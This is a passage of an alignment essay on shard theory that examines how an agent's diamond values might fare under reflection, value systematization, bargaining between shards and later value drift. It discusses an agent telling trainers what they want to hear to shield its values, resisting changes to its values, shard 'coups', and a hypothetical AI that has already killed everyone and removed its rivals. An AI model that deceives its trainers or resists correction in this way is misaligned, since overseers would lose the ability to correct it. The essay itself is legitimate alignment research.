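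Ordinary training probably favours the acquiring subshard. An agent that thinks about itself halfway through a maze has no diamond in view. The reward at the end can strengthen the link between such thoughts and acquiring diamonds, but it does little for the seeing subshard, which was inactive at the time. Special lessons could help the seeing subshard too. In the office example, its activation during reflection would only have to rise from 0.05 to above 0.2 for the agent to keep it. But an agent that can reason about its own values may also understand what the trainers want to hear, and could reach the approved conclusion to protect its other values. Turner put his sapphire trials early because of the risk of this kind of deception.

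Philosophers disagree about which judgements reflection should start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the mainstream view, that a person should use only considered judgements, the ones he makes when his moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. An agent that followed this rule might ignore whatever it felt in front of a diamond. David Lewis was more inclusive. He held that we haven't reached a real equilibrium if our official theories disagree with what we can't help thinking once we leave the philosophy room. By his standard, an agent that resolved to stop looking at diamonds but still stared at the next one it saw wouldn't have finished reflecting.

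### Making several values into one

So far the agent has kept or discarded its values one at a time, but it might instead find a simpler value that seems to explain several of them. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization in *Value systematization* (2023), and defines it as learning to represent old values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. He compares it to physics, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

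Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides others. Similarly, a childhood wish to win games can grow into a wish for large-scale achievement, and someone who objects separately to pollution and felled forests may come to see both objections as parts of being an environmentalist.

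In this process, simplicity favours a single value that gives clear answers in many situations, while conservatism, in Ngo's sense, favours keeping the values and goals the agent already has. Utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, since accepting it means accepting many conclusions that offend their original intuitions.

Turner's agent has plenty to simplify. Here are some single values that could replace parts of his list.

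| New value | What it roughly covers | What the agent may give up |
|---|---|---|
| More diamonds should exist | Producing and acquiring diamonds | Owning, approaching and seeing them |
| The agent should have diamonds at hand | Acquiring, approaching and seeing them | Diamonds it can never reach |
| More power | Seeking power, acquiring, winning | Diamonds, except as a means |
| More reward | Everything the trainers rewarded | Diamonds, if reward comes without them |

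Conservatism favours the first two. Ngo is more worried about changes like the third. He suggests that an AI which values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might merge them all into a single goal of gaining power over the world.

The outcome in the last row would end the diamond value, and some people think it could happen. A participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought smarter networks might come to represent reward itself as an abstract concept, whereas simpler ones respond only to things that correlate with it. People, similarly, sometimes pursue fun or excitement for its own sake. Ngo grants that reward is a very simple concept during training but thinks it becomes unclear once training stops, because nothing then determines what would count as reward. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that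 an AI might care about reward only in episodes that end up in its training data. Ngo replied that this idea also has too many messy edge cases, such as an episode whose inclusion depends on what the AI does in it. He therefore expects further simplification to push an AI towards caring about outcomes in the world.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its trainers then put it in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources, and if the narrower value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. Similarly, many people start by wanting to do good in general and gradually come to care about one cause.

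The two processes can also work together. If an agent unites nine of its ten values, the tenth looks like a complicated exception, and dropping it makes the whole much simpler. The seeing subshard could easily be that tenth value. If the agent had recast all its other values as wanting more diamonds to exist, its value about what is in front of its cameras would be the only one that didn't fit.

### How far would the simplifying go?

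In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky has warned about, an AI's values become so simple that it fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that simplification goes that far. First, the AI's earlier self would find squiggles an alien and undesirable goal, and if it were even as conservative as people are, it would hesitate to change so radically. Ngo expects early AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains and so have less need to simplify. Second, the simplest values needn't be about the smallest things. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "power" or "human flourishing" might be about as simple for it as a molecular shape.

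Both reasons are less reassuring about diamonds. A diamond is already a small repeated pattern of atoms, so the step from valuing gems to valuing carbon bonds is much shorter than the step from valuing people to valuing squiggles. Conservatism might preserve the agent's interest in stones it can cut, own and look at, but Pope expected the agent to prefer those to giant slabs anyway.

Ngo calls the idea speculative. Most of his examples come from human morality, and he warns against relying on them too much, since people have a much weaker urge to systematize in other areas and seldom look for the principle behind their taste in food, for example. One reader added that even the urge to systematize morality may belong mainly to modern, educated Westerners, who learned the habit from science.

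It also matters whether training or the agent itself does the simplifying. Ordinary training has a bias towards simple solutions, and engineers often strengthen it, for example by penalising large connection weights. Turner's argument about bidding down bad settlements applies only when the agent makes the change itself, because if training merges the diamond subshards, the agent never considers a proposal. Another reader thought Ngo had described the training case well, but not the case of an AI that suddenly gains the ability to rewrite itself, whose values might briefly change in quite idiosyncratic ways.

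### Why give up X, Y and Z for W?

A commenter on *Value systematization* disputed the idea that an agent would choose to do this. Suppose it cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake, and then finds a simple W that generates all three. The commenter saw no reason for it to rewrite itself to care about W. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. To go further, it would need a desire for simple values that outweighed the values it was simplifying, and the commenter noted that having no values would be simplest of all.

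The commenter had another explanation for why people seem to systematize. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and starts to think about whole countries will find it useful to aim for a healthy economy, since that helps Alice and Bob. An ideal agent would remember that the economy was only a means, but people forget this and come to care about the economy for its own sake. On this account, this change in values is a kind of error that a careful agent could avoid.

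Ngo answered that the old values often aren't defined well enough to hold on to. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion, mixed with religious beliefs, that animals suited their surroundings. Darwin gave them a better concept, and they realised that the old one hadn't quite made sense. Values can have the same problem. A rule against lying may not specify what counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with another rule. Someone with that rule can keep his rules and accept the gaps, or he can adopt something more general that fills them and may change the rules a good deal.

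The commenter replied that when two rules conflict, people who live by rules hesitate and then pick one, as if adding up the rules' strengths, rather than becoming unable to act. Ngo thought this description was wrong. Many people believe it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, and wrong to push someone in front of it. They also believe that using a lever is morally no different from using their hands. Adding up strengths doesn't remove the problem, because the answer then depends on exactly how the person weighs rules in the rare cases where they conflict, which nothing has settled.

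Other readers asked why he couldn't follow whichever intuition felt stronger at the time, as people constantly do, or make an exception for each hard case. Expert chess players seem to do something like the second, since their rules grow more detailed and less explicit with practice.

By the end, Ngo agreed that an agent with no preference for simplicity and no gaps in its concepts would have no reason to replace its values. But he thinks nearly every real agent has such a preference and such gaps. The commenter agreed that a preference for simplicity could change an agent's values but doubted that it is particularly strong, even in people.

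The value of seeing nearby diamonds is underdefined. "Nearby" made sense when the agent was one robot in one room, but by the time it reflects, it may be taking over server farms around the world and could have cameras on every continent. It then has to decide whether a diamond is nearby if one of those cameras is pointing at it, and whether a recording counts. Ngo is therefore right that the agent can't just keep the value as it was. But it could settle these questions with a technical rule, such as counting only live images of diamonds within ten metres of a camera, without wanting any more diamonds than before.

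### Coffee

Turner wondered why one person can like coffee and another dislike it without the two becoming bitter enemies once each has fully followed through on their values. He suspected it was because people have thousands of subshards and don't maximise any one criterion. Wentworth thought shards had nothing to do with it, because someone who likes coffee wants to drink it but doesn't particularly want to fill the universe with it, or much care whether anyone else drinks it. The preference isn't about what the world should be like, so people who differ on it have little reason to fight.

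This explains why reflection puts pressure on Soares's bomber but not on the coffee drinker. The bomber thinks people matter, and people far away are still people, so he has two attitudes to the same kind of thing. The coffee drinker's indifference to coffee on distant planets doesn't conflict with anything he believes about the coffee in his cup, so he has nothing to correct. A value can therefore stay tied to its situation however much the agent reflects, provided it was about the agent's own activity from the start.

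An agent with values of this kind need not aim for the best total over its lifetime. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that a person with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie now for a 10% chance of avoiding 20 lies later, even though doing so would prevent two lies on average.

A desire that arises only in some situations, like a taste for coffee, can still lead an agent to consume a lot over a long life. Someone who drank three cups a day for a billion years would need about 1.1 trillion cups. An agent that liked looking at diamonds would need far fewer of them, since looking doesn't use them up, though it might want a steady supply of new ones if it grew bored with the old ones.

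### What happens to "see nearby diamonds"

Of Turner's subshards, the one for seeing diamonds is most like a taste for coffee. It might broaden into the belief that diamonds should exist everywhere if the agent treated its interest in the stone on the table as a discovery about diamonds, as the bomber might discover that distant people matter. But the subshard gives the agent little reason to do so, since no one would see diamonds buried in an asteroid that no one ever visits. When active, the subshard would bid against replacing the aim of seeing diamonds with the aim that they merely exist, by the same reasoning that Turner used against Soares. It could support a different broadening, which is to put cameras near more of the diamonds that already exist.

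The seeing subshard could more easily remain a local pleasure. The agent has a reason to keep the time it spends looking at diamonds from making it miss out on others, but it can do that by rearranging its day. The defender of shard theory who discussed dogs and diamonds also pointed out that an agent wouldn't put much effort into planning for strange situations it never expects to meet. Reflection can even make a value more local. The commenter who argued over X, Y and Z noted that an agent wastes computation when it considers a value that its other values are certain to outweigh. If the value affects the decision only in some cases, the agent can save effort by replacing it with one that activates only in those cases. For the seeing subshard, those are mostly the cases where a diamond is already in front of the agent.

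If the urge never outweighs the agent's other values, the same reasoning implies that the agent should delete it. The commenter imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would always lose more by killing than the thrill was worth, so he trains himself out of the urge. The agent would lose far less by looking at diamonds, so it would be more likely to drop the urge because it made the decision in an office with no diamonds, or because the urge complicated an otherwise simple set of values. If the agent disowned the urge but couldn't remove it, it might do as Pope's dieters do and keep the temptation, in this case diamonds, out of sight.

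A value tied to a particular situation seems most likely to survive as a local pleasure if the agent is fairly conservative, and to be deleted if the agent prizes simplicity or reflects with few of its shards active. Neither outcome would limit the agent's desire for diamonds in general, because the acquiring subshard is already active in most situations and already concerns diamonds the agent can't see. Wentworth doubted that the training would produce that subshard. If he was right, the agent might have no use for a distant asteroid, just as a coffee drinker has no use for a distant plantation, unless its power-seeking shard led it to pursue the asteroid for another purpose.

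## What would the shards agree to when they bargain?

If several of the agent's values survive reflection, they have to share one body and one supply of matter and energy. In Alex Turner's (TurnTrout's) story, they do this through the values handshake. The shards active at that moment settle on a utility function to stop the agent from wasting things that its main shards favour. The function is "reflectively stable", meaning the agent wouldn't want to change it after thinking it over, and "globally activated", meaning it applies in every situation. It covers quantities such as diamonds acquired, seconds near diamonds, seconds spent seeing them, power gained and games won. Until then, the subshards that pursue diamonds most aggressively have mostly been in control.

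The story doesn't give the terms of the handshake. In a later exchange with Wentworth, Turner guessed that a shard's influence on the settlement would be roughly proportional to its strength, once that strength passed some cutoff. He thought his own urge to avoid spiders might fall below the cutoff and have no noticeable effect on his final values. He also suggested that a very weak shard might never connect to the agent's planner, which would be one reason for a cutoff.

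On this guess, Turner welcomed a large number of subshards. He argued that the more interests are represented in the bargaining, the better the chance that one of them is what the trainers wanted. This helps only if a shard that takes part can expect to get some of what it values.

### Two rules for a settlement

Economists have two standard models of how to combine several parties' interests, and they can give very different results.

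The first comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each member of a group has preferences over lotteries that fit a utility function, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require, and that the group's own preferences do too. It also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, and that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

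*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

If the group also favours any change that benefits some members and harms none, all the weights are positive, though the theorem doesn't determine how large they are. Shards fit the assumption of shared probabilities better than people do, because they draw on the same world model. The assumption that the group's preferences fit a utility function is more doubtful, because not every agent needs such preferences to avoid exploitation.

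John Nash's solution, from 1950, starts with what each party would get if there were no deal. Call this *n*ᵢ for party *i*. The parties know which outcomes they could reach together, and they can randomise among them. Nash asked for a rule that wastes nothing, treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, and ignores both the scale on which anyone measures utility and the removal of options that nobody would have chosen. Only one rule qualifies, which is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over no deal. Without the demand for equal treatment, the gains can carry different weights as exponents:

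*N* = (*u*₁ − *n*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *n*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Nash's rule leaves every party at least as well off as it would be with no deal, whereas Harsanyi's sum can leave a party with nothing if that raises the total.

### Dividing a million units

In a simple example, an agent has a million units of resources and only two shards. The diamond shard has a weight of 0.3, and its value rises by one for each unit put into diamonds. The games shard has a weight of 0.7, and its value rises by one for each unit put into games until it reaches its maximum at ten. Without a deal, both shards get nothing.

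Under the weighted sum, each of the first ten units adds 0.7 if it goes to games and 0.3 if it goes to diamonds, so those units go to games. More units would add nothing for games, so the rest go to diamonds. Under the Nash rule, moving the tenth unit from diamonds to games raises the games part of the product by nearly 8% and lowers the diamond part by about 0.00003%. Moving an eleventh would only lower the diamond part. Both rules therefore give 10 units to games and 999,990 to diamonds.

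The result changes if the games shard has no ceiling either. The weighted sum then gains 0.7 from every unit spent on games and 0.3 from every unit spent on diamonds, so maximising it leaves nothing for diamonds, while the Nash rule divides the units in proportion to the weights.

| Games shard | Rule | Units for diamonds | Units for games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by ten units | Weighted sum | 999,990 | 10 |
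| Satisfied by ten units | Nash | 999,990 | 10 |
| Always values more | Weighted sum | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Always values more | Nash | 300,000 | 700,000 |

Limited values take few resources to satisfy. In the first two rows, the diamond shard is the weaker party and still gets 99.999% of everything. An observer would probably take the agent for a diamond maximiser, although games always come first in its settlement. A mixture of values can therefore produce nearly the same future as a single-minded agent, as long as only one of the values is unlimited. If the weights were reversed, with 0.7 for diamonds, the weighted sum would take even the last ten units away from games, while games would keep them under the Nash rule.

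Limited values take slightly more resources if the agent wants to be sure of satisfying them, as with the vaults that guarded a thousand diamonds. Suppose each stock of ten units has a one in ten chance of being lost, and the games shard's value is the chance that at least one stock survives. Under the Nash rule, the agent sets aside six separate stocks, because a seventh would add too little to justify giving up more diamonds. Games then use 60 units instead of ten, leaving 999,940 for diamonds.

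### Which of the agent's values are limited?

The quantities in Turner's handshake are hard to divide into one unlimited value and several modest ones. The agent seems to need few resources to accumulate seconds near diamonds or seconds seeing them, since it can spend all day beside the same stone. But it could need far more if it ran a billion copies of itself and counted each copy's seconds separately.

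Games won could be an unlimited quantity too. An agent that counted victories could fill a planet with computers playing noughts and crosses, because nothing in Turner's curriculum would teach it that some number of wins is enough. The reward shard favours a high number where the agent's reward used to be recorded. If that number has a maximum, the agent can set it once and guard it. If it has no maximum, the agent will always want more memory to store a larger one.

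The power shard is the diamond shard's most serious rival, because more energy in reserve always means more options. The two shards agree up to a point, since the agent needs power to make diamonds. But making diamonds uses up energy, so the agent eventually has to choose between saving more energy and making more diamonds. Whether it resembles a diamond maximiser depends more on how the power shard's value grows than on how many small pleasures the agent has to accommodate.

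### Different comets for different uses

The weighted sum was harsh in the last example partly because every unit was equally good for both uses, whereas real resources vary. Turner expected shards to gain from trade and specialisation. He imagined an agent with one shard for diamonds and another for staples, where one kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for diamonds.

Suppose a carbon-rich comet could be made into 100 diamonds or ten staples, and a metal-rich comet into ten diamonds or 100 staples. If the diamond shard and the staple shard split each comet in half, they get 55 diamonds and 55 staples. If the diamond shard takes the carbon-rich comet and the staple shard takes the metal-rich one, they get 100 diamonds and 100 staples.

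The weighted sum now works well for the diamond shard, which is the weaker one. With weights of 0.3 for diamonds and 0.7 for staples, the carbon comet is worth 30 as diamonds and 7 as staples, so it goes to diamonds. The metal comet is worth 3 as diamonds and 70 as staples, so it goes to staples. The Nash rule gives the same division. Under the weighted sum, the diamond shard would keep the carbon comet until the staples shard's weight was more than ten times its own.

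A varied universe therefore makes the exact weights matter less. But the agent may find ways to turn almost any matter into whatever it likes, and energy is useful for everything. The more freely it can convert matter, the more its situation resembles the case of the million identical units, and the more the exact weights matter.

### A deal that outlives its circumstances

The two rules are more closely related than the table suggests. Once the parties have reached a Nash deal, some weighted sum always scores that deal at least as high as any other option they had. The weight on each party's utility in this sum is

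*w*ᵢ / (*u*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is what the party gets under the deal. An agent can therefore write its bargain down as a utility function. The trouble is that these weights depend on the gains, and so on what the agent was able to do on the day of the bargain.

In the 30 to 70 split, the weights are 0.3 / 300,000 for diamonds and 0.7 / 700,000 for games. Both are one in a million, so the new function values a diamond and a unit of games equally. Every division of the million units therefore scores the same, and the agent needs a separate rule to stick to the split it chose. If the agent then discovered how to make two diamonds from each unit, it would maximise the function by putting every unit into diamonds, or into games if it had discovered how to produce those with fewer units. If the shards bargained again after either discovery, they would still divide the units 30 to 70.

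A deal is more stable when one shard wants only a limited amount. If ten units satisfy the games shard, its weight is 0.7 / 10, compared with 0.3 / 999,990 for diamonds. Until ten units have gone to games, each one counts as much as about 233,000 diamonds, so doubling the output of diamonds doesn't change the deal.

Shards with unlimited values might still prefer fixed weights if they could anticipate changes in what their resources can produce. For example, there might be an even chance that each unit of resources will make either two diamonds or one game, and an even chance that it will make either one diamond or two games. With a million units, an agent that always divided them equally would expect 750,000 diamonds and 750,000 games. An agent that put everything into whichever good it could make more of would expect a million of each. Both shards gain on average, though one of them will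 end up with nothing. That shard would have reason to break the deal, but it can't if the new utility function has already replaced it.

The defender of shard theory who discussed dogs and diamonds had a looser arrangement in mind, in which the agent makes a utility function for its own use, as a rule of thumb for the situations it expects to meet. If that function suddenly favoured a world without games, the agent could make another. The agreement reached in Turner's handshake is more final, so an unforeseen discovery could do much more harm to whichever value became harder to satisfy relative to the others.

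### From bids to a settlement

An agent made of shards doesn't obviously use either rule. Turner says the handshake is among shards, not agents. Most shards don't plan, so the agent's planner has to draft a utility function, and the shards can only bid on it as they would on any other plan.

If each shard's bid rises in proportion to what it would get from a draft, the draft's score is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with activations as the weights. Harsanyi's theorem is difficult to apply to people because there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's utility with another's. Shards avoid this difficulty because their bids add up to one score, so they are already on the same scale.

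A bid might rise more slowly than that. If it rises with the logarithm of what the shard would get, the highest-scoring draft divides the resources in proportion to the activations. That draft also maximises the Nash product, taking the no-deal outcome to be that the shards get nothing. There are many possibilities in between. Here is how a million units would divide between two shards with activations of 0.3 and 0.7 if both bids grew in the same way.

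| Bid on a draft that gives the shard *x* units | Units for diamonds | Units for games |
|---|---|---|
| log *x* | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| √*x* | 155,172 | 844,828 |
| *x*^0.9 | 209 | 999,791 |
| *x* | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Turner's guess that influence is roughly proportional to strength fits the first row. In the lower rows, a moderately weaker shard gets much less than its proportional share, so having more interests represented in the bargain is less reassuring.

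His lotteries put the diamond shard in the lower rows of the table, because only power curves with an exponent above about 0.76 pass them. If the games shard's bids grew at least that fast, the diamond shard would get at most about 3% of the units. But if the diamond shard's bid is proportional to *x* and the games shard's is log *x*, games get only two or three units. Training an agent to be greedy for diamonds therefore works well if its other values level off, but badly if a stronger shard is just as greedy.

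The outcome also depends on which utility functions the planner drafts. An agent that drafted only three would adopt the best of those three. It might never draft one that kept ten units for games, even though both rules would recommend it.

### Shards that miss the handshake

Only shards that are active at the time take part in the bargaining. The shards for acquiring diamonds and seeking power would be present almost anywhere, but the games shard would have little influence in an empty server hall.

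The table below uses made-up strengths for four shards. Bids are assumed to grow logarithmically, so shares follow activation. In the server hall, the last two shards have an activation of 0.05.

| Shard | Strength | Share with a game running and a diamond in view | Share in the server hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | 40 | 40% | 56% |
| Power-seeking | 30 | 30% | 42% |
| Games | 20 | 20% | 1.4% |
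| Seeing diamonds | 10 | 10% | 0.7% |

A cutoff like the one Turner described could remove the last two entirely. The timing of the agreement would then matter too, so the acquiring subshard would bid for any plan that had the shards settle in the server hall.

An absent shard may still have some leverage. The agent can predict that the seeing subshard will activate the next time a diamond is in view and bid to break the settlement. If that bid could succeed, the agent has reason to offer the subshard something in advance. That reason disappears if the agent can rewrite itself so thoroughly that the subshard never activates.

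Turner raises a related open question. If an agent that thought it was a robot discovers that it is running on a server farm, would its value of being near diamonds still activate properly? If not, the diamond shard would be left out of the bargain because the agent's beliefs about its location had changed.

The human approval shard fares worse because the AI has killed everyone by the time of the handshake, leaving no one near enough to activate it.

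### Threats and vetoes

Without a deal, the agent would carry on as before, with its shards interfering with one another, and some shards would do better than others. So far, we have instead assumed that both shards would get nothing.

In this example, both shards are again unlimited, with weights of 0.3 for diamonds and 0.7 for games. Without a deal, diamonds would get 400,000 units, games would get 100,000, and the agent would waste the remaining 500,000. Under the Nash rule, diamonds get 30% of those 500,000 units and games get 70%, on top of what each would have had without a deal. Diamonds end up with 550,000 units, compared with 300,000 in the earlier example.

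This gives a shard a reason to make the lack of a deal worse for the others. If the games shard could distract the agent during mining and cut the diamond shard's total without a deal to 100,000, the Nash deal would give the diamond shard only 340,000. The games shard would gain 210,000 units from the threat, even if it never carried the threat out.

A shard that only pushes in ways that have worked before can't devise such a threat. If distracting the agent has often led to a game, the shard might learn something similar by accident, as a child learns to throw tantrums. Turner's training setup works against this, because a distraction that delays the agent on its way to a diamond also delays its reward. Turner does worry about a cruder tactic, an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly bid for the agent to rewrite itself in their favour. A shard that is briefly in control may gain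 more from a coup than from any deal.

Wentworth doubted that having many shards makes an agent safer, but he could imagine one way in which it might. If every shard could veto plans and was an intelligent agent in its own right, even a weak shard that wanted what the trainers intended could block any plan that didn't leave it better off than the present state of the world. He thought this story relied on too many assumptions, including very intelligent shards, and it would help only if at least one shard matched the trainers' intentions exactly. Turner didn't expect shards to have vetoes, and the score for plans doesn't include any.

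Vetoes also make it less likely that the shards will end up with a utility function at all. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who argues Wentworth's case points out that a system can lack a utility function even if nobody can pump resources out of it. Ruling this out requires assuming that the system won't pass up certain gains. Shards with vetoes can lack a utility function in this way, as John and David did when they got stuck with mushroom pizza.

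### When weaker shards combine

Turner's hope for a proportional share faces a different problem if several shards favour the same plan. In *Value systematization*, Ngo warns that negotiations between shards might lead to coalitions "which give some shards almost no power". His example is a person who strongly values honesty for its own sake but, after becoming a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects and starts lying whenever it is useful.

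If the strengths of values simply add up, a person's strongest value can lose to several weaker ones. Suppose honesty has a strength of 10, and kindness, loyalty and fairness have a strength of 4 each. If all three favour a lie that would help a friend, their combined strength of 12 exceeds honesty's 10, and the person lies. If the person then adopts a general principle of promoting welfare because it usually satisfies those three values, honesty loses in every such case from then on.

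The diamond shard could similarly be twice as strong as the power-seeking shard and still lose to a coalition of power-seeking, winning games and curiosity, all of which would benefit if the agent kept its resources in reserve. But the diamond subshards could form a coalition too. Acquiring, producing, approaching and seeing diamonds all require some diamonds to exist, so all of these subshards could bid for a plan to make more. They would disagree only about diamonds that the agent would never visit.

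Coalitions can also be unstable. Suppose that three equally strong shards each value only their own share of the resources, and that any two can impose a division on the third. The first two agree to take half each. The third then offers the second 60% and keeps 40%, which both prefer. The first, left with nothing, can then offer the third an even split. For any division, two of the shards can find another they both prefer, so the result depends on which proposal is current when the agent makes its settlement permanent. Nash's rule avoids this by requiring everyone's consent, and Harsanyi's by fixing the weights beforehand. An agent that drafts proposals one at a time might neither require everyone's consent nor fix the weights.

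### Wanting opposite things

Most of these deals work because the shards want different things from the same resources. When one shard directly opposes what another favours, more resources don't help, because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

Diamonds could cause such a conflict if, as Wentworth feared, the agent came to dislike distant ones. Suppose the subshard for acquiring diamonds has a weight of 0.6 and gains one point for every diamond the agent owns, wherever it is. The subshard for being near diamonds has a weight of 0.4, and it gains one point for every diamond close by and loses one for every diamond far away.

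A diamond made on a remote asteroid and left there adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the weighted sum. An agent maximising that sum makes as many as it can, which leaves the second, weaker subshard far worse off than with no deal. Under the Nash rule, the agent makes none on those terms, because the second subshard would lose. The two could still agree to bring diamonds home. If the agent brought two home for every one it left behind, the acquiring subshard would gain three points and the second would gain one. Whether the diamonds are left on the asteroid, brought home or never made therefore depends on whether the second subshard has to consent and on the resources needed to transport them.

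## Would the diamond value survive further learning and self-modification?

In Turner's story, the agent's shards reach their settlement late. Before then, its trainers keep rewarding it and it begins to modify itself, and either process could erode the diamond value. Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by rewards, in the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. His simplest example is cocaine, whose huge reward can leave a person with an unusually strong urge to take it in an unusually wide range of situations.

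### Why the agent would refuse

Turner (TurnTrout) argues that an agent which mostly cares about diamonds would resist value drift, even if it placed no separate value on keeping its values. A future self that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them, so the agent's diamond shard would push it to reject that change, as it would a utility function that produced no diamonds.

To protect its diamond value from a change, the agent needs its diamond shard to be active while it considers the change, since otherwise the shard won't influence the decision. The agent also has to predict correctly what the change would do, and it needs some way to prevent the change, which a robot in the middle of training may not have.

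Even then, the argument supports continued diamond production more strongly than it supports the survival of the diamond value. Suppose the agent can make 100 objects a day and divides them among its shards in proportion to their strength, with 60% going to diamonds. An update would double its output and reduce the diamond share to 50%. The agent would then make 100 diamonds a day instead of 60, so the diamond shard bids for the update. After ten such updates, each doubling output and cutting the share by a sixth, the agent would make about 9,900 diamonds a day, but the diamond share would be below 10%. The diamond shard might then be too weak to block an eleventh update that brought no diamonds. An agent that looked far enough ahead would stop accepting these updates before that point.

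### Rewards, new surroundings and coups

Turner expects threats to the diamond value from further training, from changes in the agent's situation and from its other shards.

In further training, rewards keep strengthening the power-seeking shard, which could outgrow the diamond shard even if the trainers never made a mistake. Badly chosen rewards would make this worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. For example, trainers might reward the agent for stockpiling energy because making diamonds takes energy, and so teach it to value the stockpile.

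An agent that can't edit itself may still influence what its rewards strengthen. Turner imagines a villain who ties a man to a chair and stimulates his brain's reward circuitry to turn him into an addict. Rewards strengthen the thoughts that came before them, even if those thoughts don't match what is happening. So in principle the man could protect his values, and become more altruistic, by imagining vividly enough that he was rescuing a puppy. Turner doubts that people can do this, but an AI might. In his curriculum every task ends beside a diamond, so the agent could keep the diamond in mind without having to pretend.

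Wentworth liked the idea but saw two large problems with it as a general defence. The victim has to detach his thoughts from reality, so the trick is useless if drift is continuous or unpredictable. It also doesn't prevent drift from causes other than rewards, such as unintended changes when an AI builds a successor.

However, a value may survive a lot of damage. Turner pictures a liking for candy as a few thousand subshards, one of which makes a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy". Someone who lost many of these subshards, or who came to salivate at the word "sweets" instead, would probably still like candy. Replacing the underlying concept of candy would do more harm. If the concept of a flower took its place, the person might start eating flowers.

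A change of surroundings can change the agent's behaviour even if its network stays the same. In another of Turner's examples, someone's concern for a man called Bill is most likely to affect their choices when they can see him. Suppose the diamond shard has a strength of 10 and the power-seeking shard a strength of 6. Both are fully active in the training mazes, so the diamond shard outweighs the power-seeking shard. The agent then moves to an office where the diamond shard is only half active, and the power-seeking shard outweighs it by 6 to 5. Turner suggests the agent could limit how strongly each shard can activate. Capping the power-seeking shard at 4 would keep the diamond shard stronger in both places, but the agent would have to install the cap before it left the mazes.

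The agent's other shards could take over suddenly, as Turner worries, but they could also take over slowly. Turner describes Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man, Rick. She wants to please Rick, which gives her a reason to convert, but her other values would oppose converting just to please him. She finds other reasons to go to church: it is respectful, it might be interesting, she will see more of Rick, and she can leave if the sermons start to persuade her. Going to church with Rick is rewarding, the reward strengthens the habit, and eventually she converts.

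One reader asked how this could work if all of Alice's shards use the same world model, since the shards opposed to converting should predict it too. Turner's best guess was that some planning is unconscious, so some shards can't access every prediction. Another reader thought Alice needed no hidden plan, because she puts the outing together from pieces that are each acceptable to all her values, and her conversion is a side effect. This second account is more worrying for the diamond agent, because it would have no hidden plan to discover by inspecting itself.

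### Backups and tripwires

Turner thinks an AI is much better placed than a person to deal with these threats. People can't see in detail how they make decisions, and they can't restore an earlier version of their brain after a mistake. The AI in his story can eventually read and edit its own network, study the records of its training and store copies of itself. It can test a change on an isolated copy while several copies of its present self look for problems, and it can reject any change it doesn't understand. Its successors will also be modified versions of itself that use many concepts it already knows, whereas human researchers have to understand minds very unlike their own.

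By this stage the AI has removed its rivals, so it can take its time. Turner adds that if the trainers believe an AI already cares about diamonds but might overlook some danger, they can tell it about the danger.

The AI can also set tripwires, automatic checks that restore an earlier version if its values shift too far. They should be automatic because a bad update could remove the AI's desire to undo it. Comparing each version with the original would catch gradual drift. If a tripwire instead compared each version with the one before and allowed the diamond shard to weaken by up to 1% each time, 100 updates could remove 63% of its strength without triggering a restoration.

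### Giving in, and failing to notice

Turner conceded that an agent might fully understand value drift and "bend to temptation" anyway. He has sometimes told himself not to open a webpage because it would change his values in a way he didn't endorse, but the thought didn't always stop him.

There is some reason to think a good predictor would resist more often. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, a collection of brief posts, peligrietzer imagines a man who cares a lot about mathematics and studies it every evening. Knowing little about drugs, he takes ketamine before studying. The studying goes terribly, but he has a good time, so the reward reinforces taking ketamine before mathematics. Meanwhile, his world model learns what the drug does to his work. As a reply to peligrietzer puts it, updates to an agent's predictions can "outpace" the updates from reward.

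The outcome depends on how fast the habit grows compared with how fast the man learns to foresee its effects. Suppose each evening on ketamine adds 1 to the habit's bid, and his mathematics shard bids 3 against taking the drug once he can foresee a wasted evening. If he learns this after one evening, he refuses the drug on the second, and the habit gets no further reward. If he takes five evenings to learn it, the habit's bid has reached 5, and he keeps taking ketamine despite knowing that it wastes his evenings.

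Prediction doesn't help the agent avoid a change it can't see. Turner imagines an update whose only effect is that the agent stops pursuing diamonds whenever it sees a red object. He calls the example unrealistic but thinks he could probably find a better one. If the trigger appears in one situation in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random situations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The agent would need to test about 30,000 situations for a 95% chance of finding it. Inspecting its network directly might be quicker, and Turner expects the agent to understand its own workings at least partly. He also expects it to know about this kind of failure and take precautions, though he grants that the problem makes self-improvement harder.

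### The robot that turns out to be a server farm

An agent's values can also change when it learns a fact about itself. Once Turner's robot discovers that it runs on servers in many places, its subshard for being near diamonds might respond to diamonds near the robot, to diamonds near any of the servers, or to nothing. If it responds to nothing, the subshard would never affect another decision, even if all its connections were intact, and a tripwire that checked only for weakened connections would not detect the loss.

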